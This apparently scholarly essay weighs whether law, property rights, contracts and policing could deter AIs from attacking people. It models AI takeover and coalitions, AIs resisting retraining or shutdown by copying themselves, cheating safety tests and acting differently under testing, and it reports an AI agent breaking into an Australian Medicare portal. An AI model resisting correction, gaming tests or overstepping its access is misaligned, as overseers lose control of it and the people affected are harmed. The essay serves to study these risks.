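### Few strong AIs and an obvious victim

Grace did not think that a wide gap in strength between AIs and people would by itself undermine law. People could be practically powerless and still be safe if there were enough strong AIs that none could easily assemble a majority. They would be less safe with only a few. If five equal AIs held nearly all the power, a plotter would need only two allies, and with the same 1 per cent chance that each reports the plot, it would stay secret 98 per cent of the time. A handful of companies now control the strongest AIs, so the present situation is much closer to five powers than to a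 thousand.

A clear dividing line between people and AIs would add to the danger. Plotters normally have to agree on a victim, but they don't need to discuss an obvious one. If every AI can guess that a breakaway would set AIs against people, each can prepare for it without sending an incriminating message. A clear line also weakens the precedent set by robbing people. The AIs may find no equally obvious group to rob next, so each may expect the robbery to stop there. In the calculation above, q would then be close to zero, and even a tiny gain would be enough.

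Legal systems have survived while failing to protect a particular group. In 1942 the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent to leave the West Coast. Many lost homes, farms and businesses, while property law continued to work for nearly everyone else. Congress apologised and paid compensation in 1988, partly because many Americans had come to see the removal as unjust. People could not count on AIs to feel similar regret.

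Grace suggested blurring the line between people and AIs through a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, and through trade and friendship between the two groups. Grace thought that giving them separate laws, like those of two foreign nations, would make matters worse. Hanson gave similar advice in 2010, in response to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. *Chalmers Reply #2* later added a more specific proposal, that courts strictly enforce contracts through which older generations save for retirement and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If these contracts were an ordinary part of contract law, later generations might hesitate to break them for fear that other contracts would fail too. Hanson considered this far easier than proving that AIs, and every AI they build, will have benign values.

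However, a law can apply to everyone and still be fatal to people. A reader of Hanson's reply imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive who needed it, but later generations would have to buy it at the market price. The same reader suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out people's savings. Neither measure would have to break a contract, and AIs that would unite against a robbery might see no reason to oppose them.

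### What colonised peoples could expect from European law

European states often kept treaties with one another while denying the same protection to the peoples they colonised. In a comment on Dai's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a prophet in a Native American tribe who advises the others to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans. The prophet would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo repeated the comparison in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, an online discussion of Hanson's views, and he expects AIs to leave people out of their agreements in the same way, even if the AIs are competing fiercely or at war with one another.

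*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, on an expedition that Spanish law did not permit, and had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo notes that he is not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI. But Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, from a history textbook, also mentions that the conquerors used divisions among local peoples.

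These cases count against the hope that rivalry among the strong will protect the weak. They are less damaging to Hanson's argument, because the Aztecs and their neighbours were not part of the Spanish legal order before the conquest, whereas AIs are starting out inside a human one, where people own the machines and write the contracts. A critic in the online discussion made the same objection to a comparison with horses, which lost out to humans, on the grounds that horses did not build humans and humans did not begin in the service of particular horses.

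Kokotajlo answered with a story about an imaginary Atlantis, whose cliffs make it impossible to invade. The Atlanteans hire Europeans as craftsmen and servants but ban themselves from learning European ideas, which represents how people may be unable to keep up with what AIs know. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1, run the economy and are far better at using the weapons. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control.

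That seems right, but Hanson's argument does not require people to stay in control. His pensioners only have to keep their savings, and the story leaves open whether the Atlanteans would keep theirs. Bengal is a less reassuring real case. The English East India Company traded there with the permission of the Mughal emperors, and in 1765 a defeated emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. For decades the Company was formally the emperor's official. Much of the old legal order survived, but the Company decided who benefited from it.

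### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the philosopher David Hume doubted that justice would apply between groups of very unequal strength. He imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never make people feel the effects of their resentment. Humanity would require people to treat the creatures gently, but people would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and the creatures could own nothing that people wanted to take. Only "compassion and kindness" would restrain the stronger side. Hume added that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians had tempted them to see that relationship in the same way, and that they had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

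Hume held that rules of justice exist because they are useful. People respect each other's property because each gains from the arrangement, but they would gain nothing by respecting the property of creatures that could not resist or retaliate. *Hume on Resentment* interprets Hume as limiting justice to a society of rough equals, whose members can make one another feel their resentment. On this reading, people would be outside that society if AIs became strong enough.

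Grace's account suggests that the weak could still be protected, because a victim's own strength matters less than whether somebody strong would take the victim's side. Like Hume's creatures, a newborn baby cannot make a thief feel its resentment, but the law protects its inheritance because other people would punish the theft. Hume's creatures have no such protectors because everyone strong belongs to the other species. Both accounts therefore imply that people would be in most danger if all the strong were AIs and none had a reason to side with people.

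### AIs that could do without law

Dai objects that AIs able to merge would not need law. Any effort to preserve human law for their sake would then probably be wasted.

Hanson thought it implausible that AIs would be so much better than people at coordination, and pointed out that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two managers who want only what is best for their company may order the same parts twice because neither knows what the other has ordered. The point about identical values is true, but it does not help people much, because a company's rules for avoiding duplicate orders do nothing to protect outsiders.

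A stronger reply is that if the ability to merge develops gradually, AIs will need contracts and courts in the meantime, and people can use that period to make their own claims an ordinary part of the law. A merger would not necessarily cancel those claims. When two companies merge, the new company normally takes over the debts of both. AIs negotiating a merger might likewise start from what each legally owns and owes, including what it owes to people.

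Still, a company that ignores the debts it has taken over can expect to be taken to court, while no one could hold to account an AI that had merged with all its rivals. Its treatment of people would depend on its goals, which Hanson's argument was meant to avoid. Even partial mergers would weaken the law. If the 1,001 AIs in the earlier example merged into five equal ones, the five would still need law among themselves, but any three of them could overturn it. Dai's objection is therefore weakest for the early years of powerful AI and grows stronger as mergers become easier.

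### AIs that write and interpret the law

The law could also stop protecting people without any plot or merger, because AIs may come to shape it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a new company whose human founder hands most of the work to AI agents. One agent might buy market data and another negotiate a patent licence. If the seller failed to deliver the data, the agent would have no legal standing to sue, but it could hire a person to act for it, and websites already offer this service.

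This part of Kolt's account supports Hanson, because AIs that rely on contracts every day have a reason to keep contract law working. But AIs are also starting to help make the law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to draft national legislation. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

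An AI that helps write the rules for AIs has a conflict of interest. Kolt suggests that such an AI might relax rules on cryptocurrency that made it harder for AIs to do business online. People may give an AI this influence without being tricked into it. Anthropic lists several Claude models as co-authors of Claude's "Constitution", the document meant to guide how Claude behaves.

Kolt also warns of a legal monoculture. If the agent that drafts a law and the agent that applies it in court run on the same underlying model, they may share its biases and misunderstandings. Constitutions separate lawmakers from judges so that each can correct the other. If one model did both jobs, the court would be less likely to notice the legislature's mistakes.

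AIs could make laws that people cannot use. They might change rules faster than people could learn them, or give reasons for judgments that only other AIs could follow. They might also require everyone to guard against more risks than a person could track. Such a rule would apply to AIs and people alike, but only AIs could obey it. Hanson's fourth premise therefore requires a single legal system that people can understand, comply with and use to defend themselves.

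If AIs also enforced the law, they could detect and punish even the smallest offences. Although this might appeal to people who depend on law for their safety, Kolt points out that it would prevent civil disobedience, which people have often used to resist unjust laws, and would give great power to whoever controlled the AIs. He compares AIs to corporations, which gained legal recognition and then used their influence to shape the law in their own interests.

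### AIs built to obey the law

Hanson's AIs obey the law because it suits them, whereas *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey it. Three years earlier, in *Law-Following AI 1*, Cullen O'Keefe had defined such an AI as one that rigorously follows a chosen set of human rules, reads them as a lawyer would, and treats them as applying to itself just as they would to a person. In the version O'Keefe had in mind, the AI follows the rules even if the person it works for wants it to break them.

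Kolt connects the proposal with an old disagreement in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about what would happen if he broke it. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that members of a healthy legal system also use its rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. Hanson's and Grace's arguments allow for every AI to be like Holmes's bad man. But threats may not work on an AI that nobody can switch off or that does not mind losing what people can take from it. An AI with the attitude Hart described would keep the law even when threats did not work.

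Even one such AI could make a plot much riskier. In the example of five equal AIs, suppose that one of the four a plotter might approach always reports crimes, but the plotter does not know which. The plotter needs two allies, so it has a 50 per cent chance of picking the one that will report it. Without the law-follower, the chance that somebody reported the plot was about 2 per cent. But if the plotter can find out which AI obeys the law, it can avoid that AI and recruit two of the others.

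AIs' obedience to the law also matters when the danger comes from the people who control them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should not give AI agents official powers until they have verified that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it. A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AIs that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle.

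Designers would have to decide which laws to include. A reader of O'Keefe's earlier essay objected, in *Law-Following AI 1*, that few laws are worth building into an AI, and that an AI which followed people's preferences would obey the good ones anyway. O'Keefe replied that he had never meant to include every law. He also thought most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it to pursue their goals. His reply is more convincing when people disagree, since an AI that follows preferences must first decide whose to follow.

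Many laws also refer to human characteristics, such as a guilty mind or the care a reasonable person would take. Lawyers could invent equivalents for AIs, or ask whether an AI's conduct would be illegal if a human did the same. Kolt notes that recent laws on advanced AI in California and New York use the second test for some serious risks, including conduct that would amount to murder or theft. O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs to have legal duties without becoming legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

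AIs that obey the letter of the law may still harm people. The security expert Bruce Schneier imagined giving an AI all the world's financial data and regulations, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expected it to find new loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice. Billions of AIs could also do great harm through small decisions that were each lawful. An AI that respected the purpose of a law would avoid some of this harm, but nobody yet knows how to train an AI to do so reliably.

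It is also hard to tell whether training has worked. Kolt reports that instructing an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour in tests. But AIs often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result, and a very capable one might break the law in ways its testers could not detect. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step.

The problem is harder if AIs write the laws that other AIs must obey. A perfectly law-abiding AI would help carry out a vote to remove oxygen from the air if the legislature had followed the correct procedure. Designers could tell AIs to prioritize a few basic protections for people, which no ordinary vote could remove, but someone, possibly another AI, would still have to interpret those protections.

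The proposal also conflicts with Grace's advice to avoid separate laws for people and AIs. A legal system that gives AIs duties but no rights clearly separates them from people. An AI that owns nothing and cannot enforce a contract has little to lose if the law breaks down.

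## Property and contract rights for AIs

A fine does not deter an AI that owns nothing, and a threat of shutdown has little effect if the owner plans to shut the AI down anyway. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, therefore propose that capable AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is one of the two philosophers behind the model of attack and defence described earlier. They want to keep people safe, so their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

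### Why both sides would attack under present law

The law treats an AI as its developer's property. Suppose an AI shares 40 per cent of its developer's goals, and a replacement would share 80 per cent. The developer will want to retrain the AI or switch it off. Either would stop the AI from achieving its present goals, so it has a reason to resist, perhaps by copying itself to computers elsewhere. The police, the courts and if necessary the army would then help the developer, so an AI that foresaw this would have to prepare for a fight with people in general.

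Salib and Goldstein model relations between people and AIs as a two-player game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking complete control of them, and AIs attack by permanently disabling people.

| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs ignore people** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

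The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side does nothing. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

The payoffs assume that the AIs have a real chance of winning but cannot be sure of it, and that a surprise attack yields a large gain. If a surprise attack yielded only 2,500, because it destroyed more of what it captured, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. The model therefore shows how present law could lead to war, but not that it will. It also treats humanity as a single player, although one company might decide to retrain an AI and leave everyone else to face the consequences.

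### Why protection from harm would not be enough

A more obvious reform would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained against their will. Their owners could still make them work all day on other people's goals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this right raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers its owners' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight, which would get it 1,000, and its owners would rather exploit it than leave it alone, which would get them 3,000.

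This peace is fragile. People have to give up more than 1,000, or the AI will fight, but they also have to keep more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting it. Such a right can therefore keep the peace only if exploiting a defenceless AI was worth more than 4,000 to begin with. The arrangement also makes it dangerous for people to leave the AI alone, even out of kindness, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them.

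AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Everything it gives them is a loss to their owners, who would be tempted to evade or repeal it. For example, a company that could not delete an old model might give nearly all its computers to a new one, leaving the old model almost nothing to run on.

### Why trade could be worth more than an attack

Trade can benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Without enforceable contracts, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing back. A court can remove the gain from cheating by ordering the cheater to pay damages.

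People and AIs could also sign a contract not to attack each other, but it would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court able to enforce it. Courts can enforce ordinary deals, such as a contract for one vaccine, so Salib and Goldstein rely on large numbers of these instead. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, which would also end any further trade.

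They say that players who care less about later deals will usually need more of them. But if the players discount the future heavily enough, no number of deals will be worth as much as the attack. If δ, again the weight on the next round, is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, less than the attack. Trade matches the attack only when δ is at least 0.9994. With one deal a day, that means a deal a year from now would have to count for about 80 per cent as much as one today. If each deal were worth 30 instead of 3, it would have to count for only about 11 per cent as much.

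A more serious problem is that the model counts the winner's gains only once. An AI that captured factories and chips could use them forever, so patience would make conquest more attractive too. The choice would then depend on whether people add more to the AI's income each year than they use up.

An AI that would gain more from peaceful trade than from war may still attack if it fears that people will attack. Suppose trading is worth 6,000 to the AI if people also trade and nothing if they attack, while attacking is worth 5,000 if people trade and 1,000 if they attack. The AI should trade only if it expects people to trade with a probability above 50 per cent. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000, the probability need only be above about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could raise this expectation by granting rights early, while they could still take everything an AI produces,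 because a promise is easier to believe when people give something up to make it.

In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib thought that relying on reputation instead of new laws would not be enough in a large economy, which also needs courts that strangers can use. Filan had pointed out that suing a company often costs more than the purchase was worth, and that companies mostly behave well because customers can complain in public. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but thought it worked best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly.

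Reputation is also little help to an AI that is its owner's property, because the owner can legally take everything its customers pay it, however honest they are. Salib and Goldstein mention a parallel in the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the fortunes of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to an arrested merchant could not get it back, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with even reliable Portuguese ones.

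There is some evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But everyone involved was human and would probably still have something to sell the following year, whereas people might not always have something to sell to AIs.

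### What people could sell to a better worker

An AI could be better than people at everything and still gain by hiring them. A worker has a *comparative advantage* in a job if they give up less by doing it than someone else would. An AI can copy itself but not the chips it runs on, so each job uses computing time it could have spent on something else.

Suppose an AI earns $60 an hour designing drugs. Using a robot to clean a rack of servers would take two hours of its computing time, which would cost it $120 in lost earnings. A person would need a whole day to clean the rack, and could otherwise earn $50 that day. If the AI pays the person $100 to do the job, the AI saves $20 and the person earns twice what they could earn otherwise. The person needs $70 a day to live, so they have $30 left over.

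Now suppose the robot improves and the AI needs only one hour to clean the rack. Nothing else changes.

| | Job takes the AI two hours | Job takes the AI one hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Most the AI would pay** | $120 | $60 |
| **Least the person would accept** | $50 | $50 |
| **Cost of living** | $70 | $70 |
| **Value of the work minus cost of living** | $50 | −$10 |

The AI and the worker can still gain from trade. At a wage of $55 a day, the AI saves $5 and the worker earns $5 more than elsewhere. But the worker can no longer live on that wage, because food costs $70 a day. In this case, Salib and Goldstein's argument no longer gives the AI an economic reason to keep people alive. An AI that seized everything would now save $10 a day by letting the worker starve. Before the robot improved, it would have spent $70 on feeding the worker to save $120.

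The original example gives an AI a reason to keep the worker alive, but no reason to pay them $100. Like a slave owner, a conquering AI could give the worker $70 worth of food and shelter and force them to clean the racks. The worker's wage and freedom still depend on the law, or on an attack being too risky for the AI.

Salib and Goldstein think trade may become more valuable as AIs become more capable, because the AIs' time will be worth more. That depends on what the AIs get better at. If the AI in the original example doubled its earnings from drug design, cleaning the rack itself would cost it $240 in lost earnings, so it could pay a higher wage. If it instead became twice as good at cleaning racks, the wage would fall below the cost of living, as in the second column.

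It also matters which resources are scarce. People need energy to live, but not advanced chips. If energy limits what AIs can do, food and heating become more expensive and AIs have more reason to take the power stations. Salib and Goldstein reply that very capable AIs might solve this problem, for instance by building fusion reactors.

Small practical difficulties can also end the trade. Filan worried that jobs might become so complicated that an AI would do them itself instead of explaining them to a person. He also suggested that wages could be too low to live on, and Salib agreed that the theory didn't rule this out.

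The danger could begin long before wages fell that far. If both sides knew that trade would become worthless in ten years, each might try to strike first, and cooperation could break down now, as it does in any repeated game with a known last round. Filan pointed out that people might therefore be safer if AIs did not find out how long human labour would stay useful. Salib answered that the two sides could use the years of profitable trade to agree on rules that made a good long-term outcome more likely, including limits on how fast AIs improve.

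### Property when nobody needs human work

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have a reason to respect people's property even if human labour were worthless, because robbing people would weaken the rules that protect the AIs' own property. Robin Hanson's argument for relying on law uses the same reasoning. Assadi adds that this can restrain AIs only if they own something.

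Assadi uses the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all, giving each of their residents roughly $3,000. Alaskans could not stop them by force. Assadi thinks the main obstacle is that the seizure would make everyone else's property seem unsafe, so people would stop working and investing. Russia's economy collapsed after the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921, although two wars also caused much of the damage.

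Other cases suggest that stealing from one group need not lead to wider theft. Assadi discusses the Cherokees, who signed treaties with the American government and took up settled farming with its encouragement. Under President Andrew Jackson, the government took their land anyway. Assadi argues that this badly hurt the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers. But white Americans did not lose confidence in their own property, and AIs might likewise see robbing people as a special case.

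Assadi accepts that AIs would have much less reason to protect property if one of them could win alone, or if they could coordinate almost perfectly. The argument therefore relies on a slow takeoff, in which many AIs become owners before any is very powerful. Assadi puts the chance of an explosive takeoff driven by better software at only 5 to 10 per cent, partly because the supply of chips could not grow fast enough. The data behind this estimate are noisy.

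Giving AIs property might also prevent them from uniting against people. Slaves often had little in common except their slavery, and some revolts ended in massacres of free people. If some AIs shared businesses and investments with people, a war between AIs and people would set those AIs against their own partners.

### AIs that become too strong

Property and contract rights cannot restrain an AI that is sure to win a war against people and has little to lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein think only an extremely powerful AI would be in that position, because war destroys things that even the winner wants. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both would prefer to divide the resources equally in peace. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it expects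 to get 76 per cent and will fight if offered less. People might then keep at most 24 per cent in peace.

People could improve their position by making war more destructive for AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. People would lose less than AIs because most everyday computing uses other hardware. If a war destroyed 40 per cent of all resources instead of 20, the same AI would expect to get 57 per cent by fighting, so people might keep up to 43. But a false alarm could be very expensive, and an AI planning an attack would try to disable the system first.

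Rights could also help an AI become unbeatable, since it could use its earnings to buy chips, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is almost certain without rights, so granting them can only prevent or delay it. But delay could still be harmful if it makes people less likely to win. Suppose they would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now and no chance later. If war is certain without rights, granting them makes defeat less likely only if the chance of a later war is below 50 per cent. If the chance of war without rights is just 20 per cent, the chance of defeat without them is 10 per cent, so the chance of a later war must be below 10 per cent. This part of the case therefore depends heavily on the assumption that present law leads to war.

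Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to tell regulators how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to make copies of themselves. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped the AI gain power, because a breach might do no immediate harm.

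Property makes such penalties possible, because an AI with savings has something to lose besides its existence. Salib told Filan that staying in business is worth more to Jeff Bezos than emptying Amazon's accounts and fleeing to Russia, which is why he doesn't do it.

But AIs with rights would be harder to control in other ways. If failing a safety test still led to shutdown or retraining, an AI would have the same reason to cheat as it has now. And an AI that could refuse further training might do so to protect its goals, even if its developer had found a dangerous fault.

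### Copies that own property and companies that build them

Courts would also have to decide which AI owned what, and it is hard to say what counts as one AI. If every conversation with a model were a separate owner, one could borrow money and end before repaying it. If all copies of a model shared an account, one careless copy could ruin the rest. Salib proposed choosing whichever unit makes contracts easiest to enforce, as when families held their property through the father, without settling what an AI really is. This is sensible, but companies already use subsidiaries to keep debts away from their main business, and copying would make that much easier for AIs.

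Developers might not want to build AIs that could leave and keep their wages. Filan suspected that the proposal would in practice halt the development of such AIs, which some of its supporters might welcome. Salib suggested that each AI could owe its maker perhaps 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had received a hundred times their investment. At 15 per cent, an AI that cost $1 billion to train and took in $2 billion a year would repay its training costs in a little over three years. That might be too slow if its customers switched to a better model after a year.

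Assadi sees the problem as partly an advantage. If AIs owned their wages, companies would need to build AIs that wanted to repay them, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, whereas Salib and Goldstein's model takes the AIs' goals as given. But the most profitable AI would willingly give its maker everything. It would own almost nothing, so it would have little to lose if property law collapsed. Its loyalty to its maker also would not necessarily make it safe for anyone else.

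### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction by passing laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho (passed in 2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, and these four states have passed them.

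Oklahoma's House approved its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In June, bills were also pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator proposed another in September.

The Regulatory Review objects that these laws settle the question permanently. Legislatures can repeal them, but while the laws are in force, they give AIs a reason to doubt that people will ever grant them rights.

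Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, thinks AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wants to stop companies from blaming their AI when a self-driving car crashes, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*.

That is a reasonable worry about Salib's approach. Under it, an AI with rights would pay for much of the harm it caused, because its developer would no longer control it. But courts can hold two parties responsible for the same harm, and Salib thought developers might still have to pay if they had trained an AI carelessly. A state could therefore keep companies liable for crashes and still let AIs own property.

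## Police: detecting and punishing AIs that break rules

Enforcing a rule against an AI, like holding a company liable for a crash, requires somebody to notice the offence, trace it to the offender and impose a penalty, or *sanction*, that the offender cares about. Each step is harder with an AI that can run in many places at once, move to machines in another country, change its name or work for an owner nobody can find.

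### When a threat deters

An offender that cares only about consequences compares the gain from an offence with the loss it can expect. A threat deters it if

chance that police catch the offender × sanction > gain.

Suppose an offence is worth 10 to an AI and police catch one offender in five. The sanction must exceed 50 to deter the offence, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 10. An AI that has only 20 to lose faces an expected loss of at most 4, however large the fine, so the threat doesn't deter it. Police could deter this AI only by catching more than half of all offenders, or more than a third if they could also take back the 10 it gained.

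Like Hanson's case for law, the condition does not depend on the AIs' values. But no penalty deters an AI that expects to seize complete control, so police have to catch it earlier, for instance when it steals computing time. Such a theft may look minor, but if it is worth 10 in itself and adds one percentage point to the AI's chance of winning a prize of 10,000, its real value is 110, and the penalty has to exceed 550.

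### The Medicare breach

Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another public body. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and that it reached both public and non-public files. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

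| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| **12 August** | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| **11 September** | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| **15 September** | Services Australia confirms the flaw in the portal | 88 |

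OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but it found the breach only when it looked back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The email then went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for a day and a half. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. According to OpenAI, the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and there was no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

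The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, so detection depended largely on whether the agent's owner searched its own records and chose to report what it found. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

A law could require such reports. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treats this as decided. But the recommendation behind the plan is only that the Australian government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has accepted this and the other 17 recommendations from an official review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also mentions plans for "significant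 penalties".

However, penalties can discourage reporting. Suppose reporting a breach would cost a company 100 in fines and lost business, and it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught if it keeps quiet. It will report only if being caught would cost it more than 500. If the government doubles the cost of reporting to 200, being caught has to cost more than 1,000. A regulator that wants reports should therefore be lenient with companies that come forward quickly and severe with those that hide a breach.

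### Finding the offender

Identifying the Medicare agent was easy because OpenAI ran it and kept the records. If someone had run an open-weight model on a rented server, investigators might have traced it only as far as the company that owned the server. Knowing which model was responsible would not have helped much, since thousands of people may run the same weights.

Copying also makes it unclear what police are looking for. Evans and colleagues point out that agents can already *fork*, or split into two versions that then act independently. Suppose an agent plans a fraud and forks, and only one version carries it out. The other remembers the plan and may share the proceeds, but it took no part in the fraud after the split. Courts might hold both versions responsible for the planning before the fork, and each version responsible for its own actions afterward. To apply such a rule, they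 would need a reliable record of when the agent forked.

Names are a poor way to track AI agents that break rules, because an agent with a bad record can register again under a new name. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted more than 770,000 registered agents, but only about 91,000 were active in the three weeks that analysts studied.

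The usual proposal is to give each agent a lasting identity based on cryptography. The agent signs its actions with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Tomašev and colleagues, who expect general AI to emerge from networks of agents, would combine such identities with activity logs that nobody can alter. But whoever copies an agent's files may copy its key too. Ruan would tie the key to a particular piece of hardware, much as David Brin would keep each AI's "soul kernel" in one place. Police could then look for a physical machine, although an agent could still lend its machine to another AI.

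Identity records also work only if others refuse to deal with an AI that has none. Customers might insist on a registered accountant, but that pressure doesn't affect a burglar, who doesn't need customers. The Medicare agent got in through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. A register of AI agents would have made no difference unless the portal had turned away unregistered visitors.

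Copying helps the police in one respect, because if one copy of a model is faulty, that is good evidence about every other copy. Investigators could also borrow Drexler's idea of restarting a saved copy, and use it to see how often the copy breaks the rule.

### Sanctions for an offender with many copies

Suppose 100 copies of an AI each commit an offence worth 10 units to a goal they all share, and police catch and delete 20 of them. If the copies care only about that goal, they have gained 1,000 units and lost the cost of starting 20 replacements. To deter them, a penalty has to affect something they have in common, such as a bank account, a licence or the model itself. Withdrawing the whole model would be a severe penalty, but the authorities would hesitate to do it if hospitals and power companies relied on the model, and an AI that expected this would be deterred less.

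Customers can punish an AI with a bad reputation by avoiding it. This costs the state nothing, but it fails if the AI can change its name or deceive people about its record. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31 per cent of the agents became deceptive during crises and accumulated wealth much faster than the honest ones.

A *bond* avoids some of these problems. The AI, or somebody on its behalf, deposits money before it starts doing business and loses the deposit if it breaks the rules. In the earlier example, an AI with only 20 to lose would need a bond of a little over 50. An honest AI would get the money back, so it would lose only what it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere, which is about 2.5 a year at 5 per cent.

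Bonds work badly where detection is poor. If police caught only one offender in a hundred, the bond would have to exceed 1,000 and would cost an honest AI about 50 a year, which might drive small businesses out of the market. The bond also has to grow with the number of copies, because 100 copies sharing a single bond of 50 could gain 1,000 together and lose no more than 50. Ruan proposes such deposits in a digital token called NETX, but works for the NetX Foundation, which has an obvious interest in the token, and illustrates the design with an imagined financial settlement rather than testing it.

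The most familiar substitute is to punish the owner, who can be found and has something to lose. Australia's review asked the government to examine options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australian law already has one for foreign bribery, which makes a company liable when someone working for it bribes a foreign official, unless the company had adequate procedures to stop it. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to search their agents' logs before anybody complained. They can usually do this for much less than the police, who first have to obtain the logs.

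Making owners liable for the harm their AIs cause gives them a reason to build and supervise those AIs carefully, but it doesn't deter the AIs themselves. It works only if the owner can still control the AI and pay for the harm. An owner might die, go bankrupt or hide behind a chain of companies while the AI kept paying for its server out of its earnings. The police would then have to go to the company that owned the server. Governments could require such companies to know who their customers are, as banks already must, and to shut down any server for which no identifiable person or company takes responsibility.

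### An experiment with enforced rules

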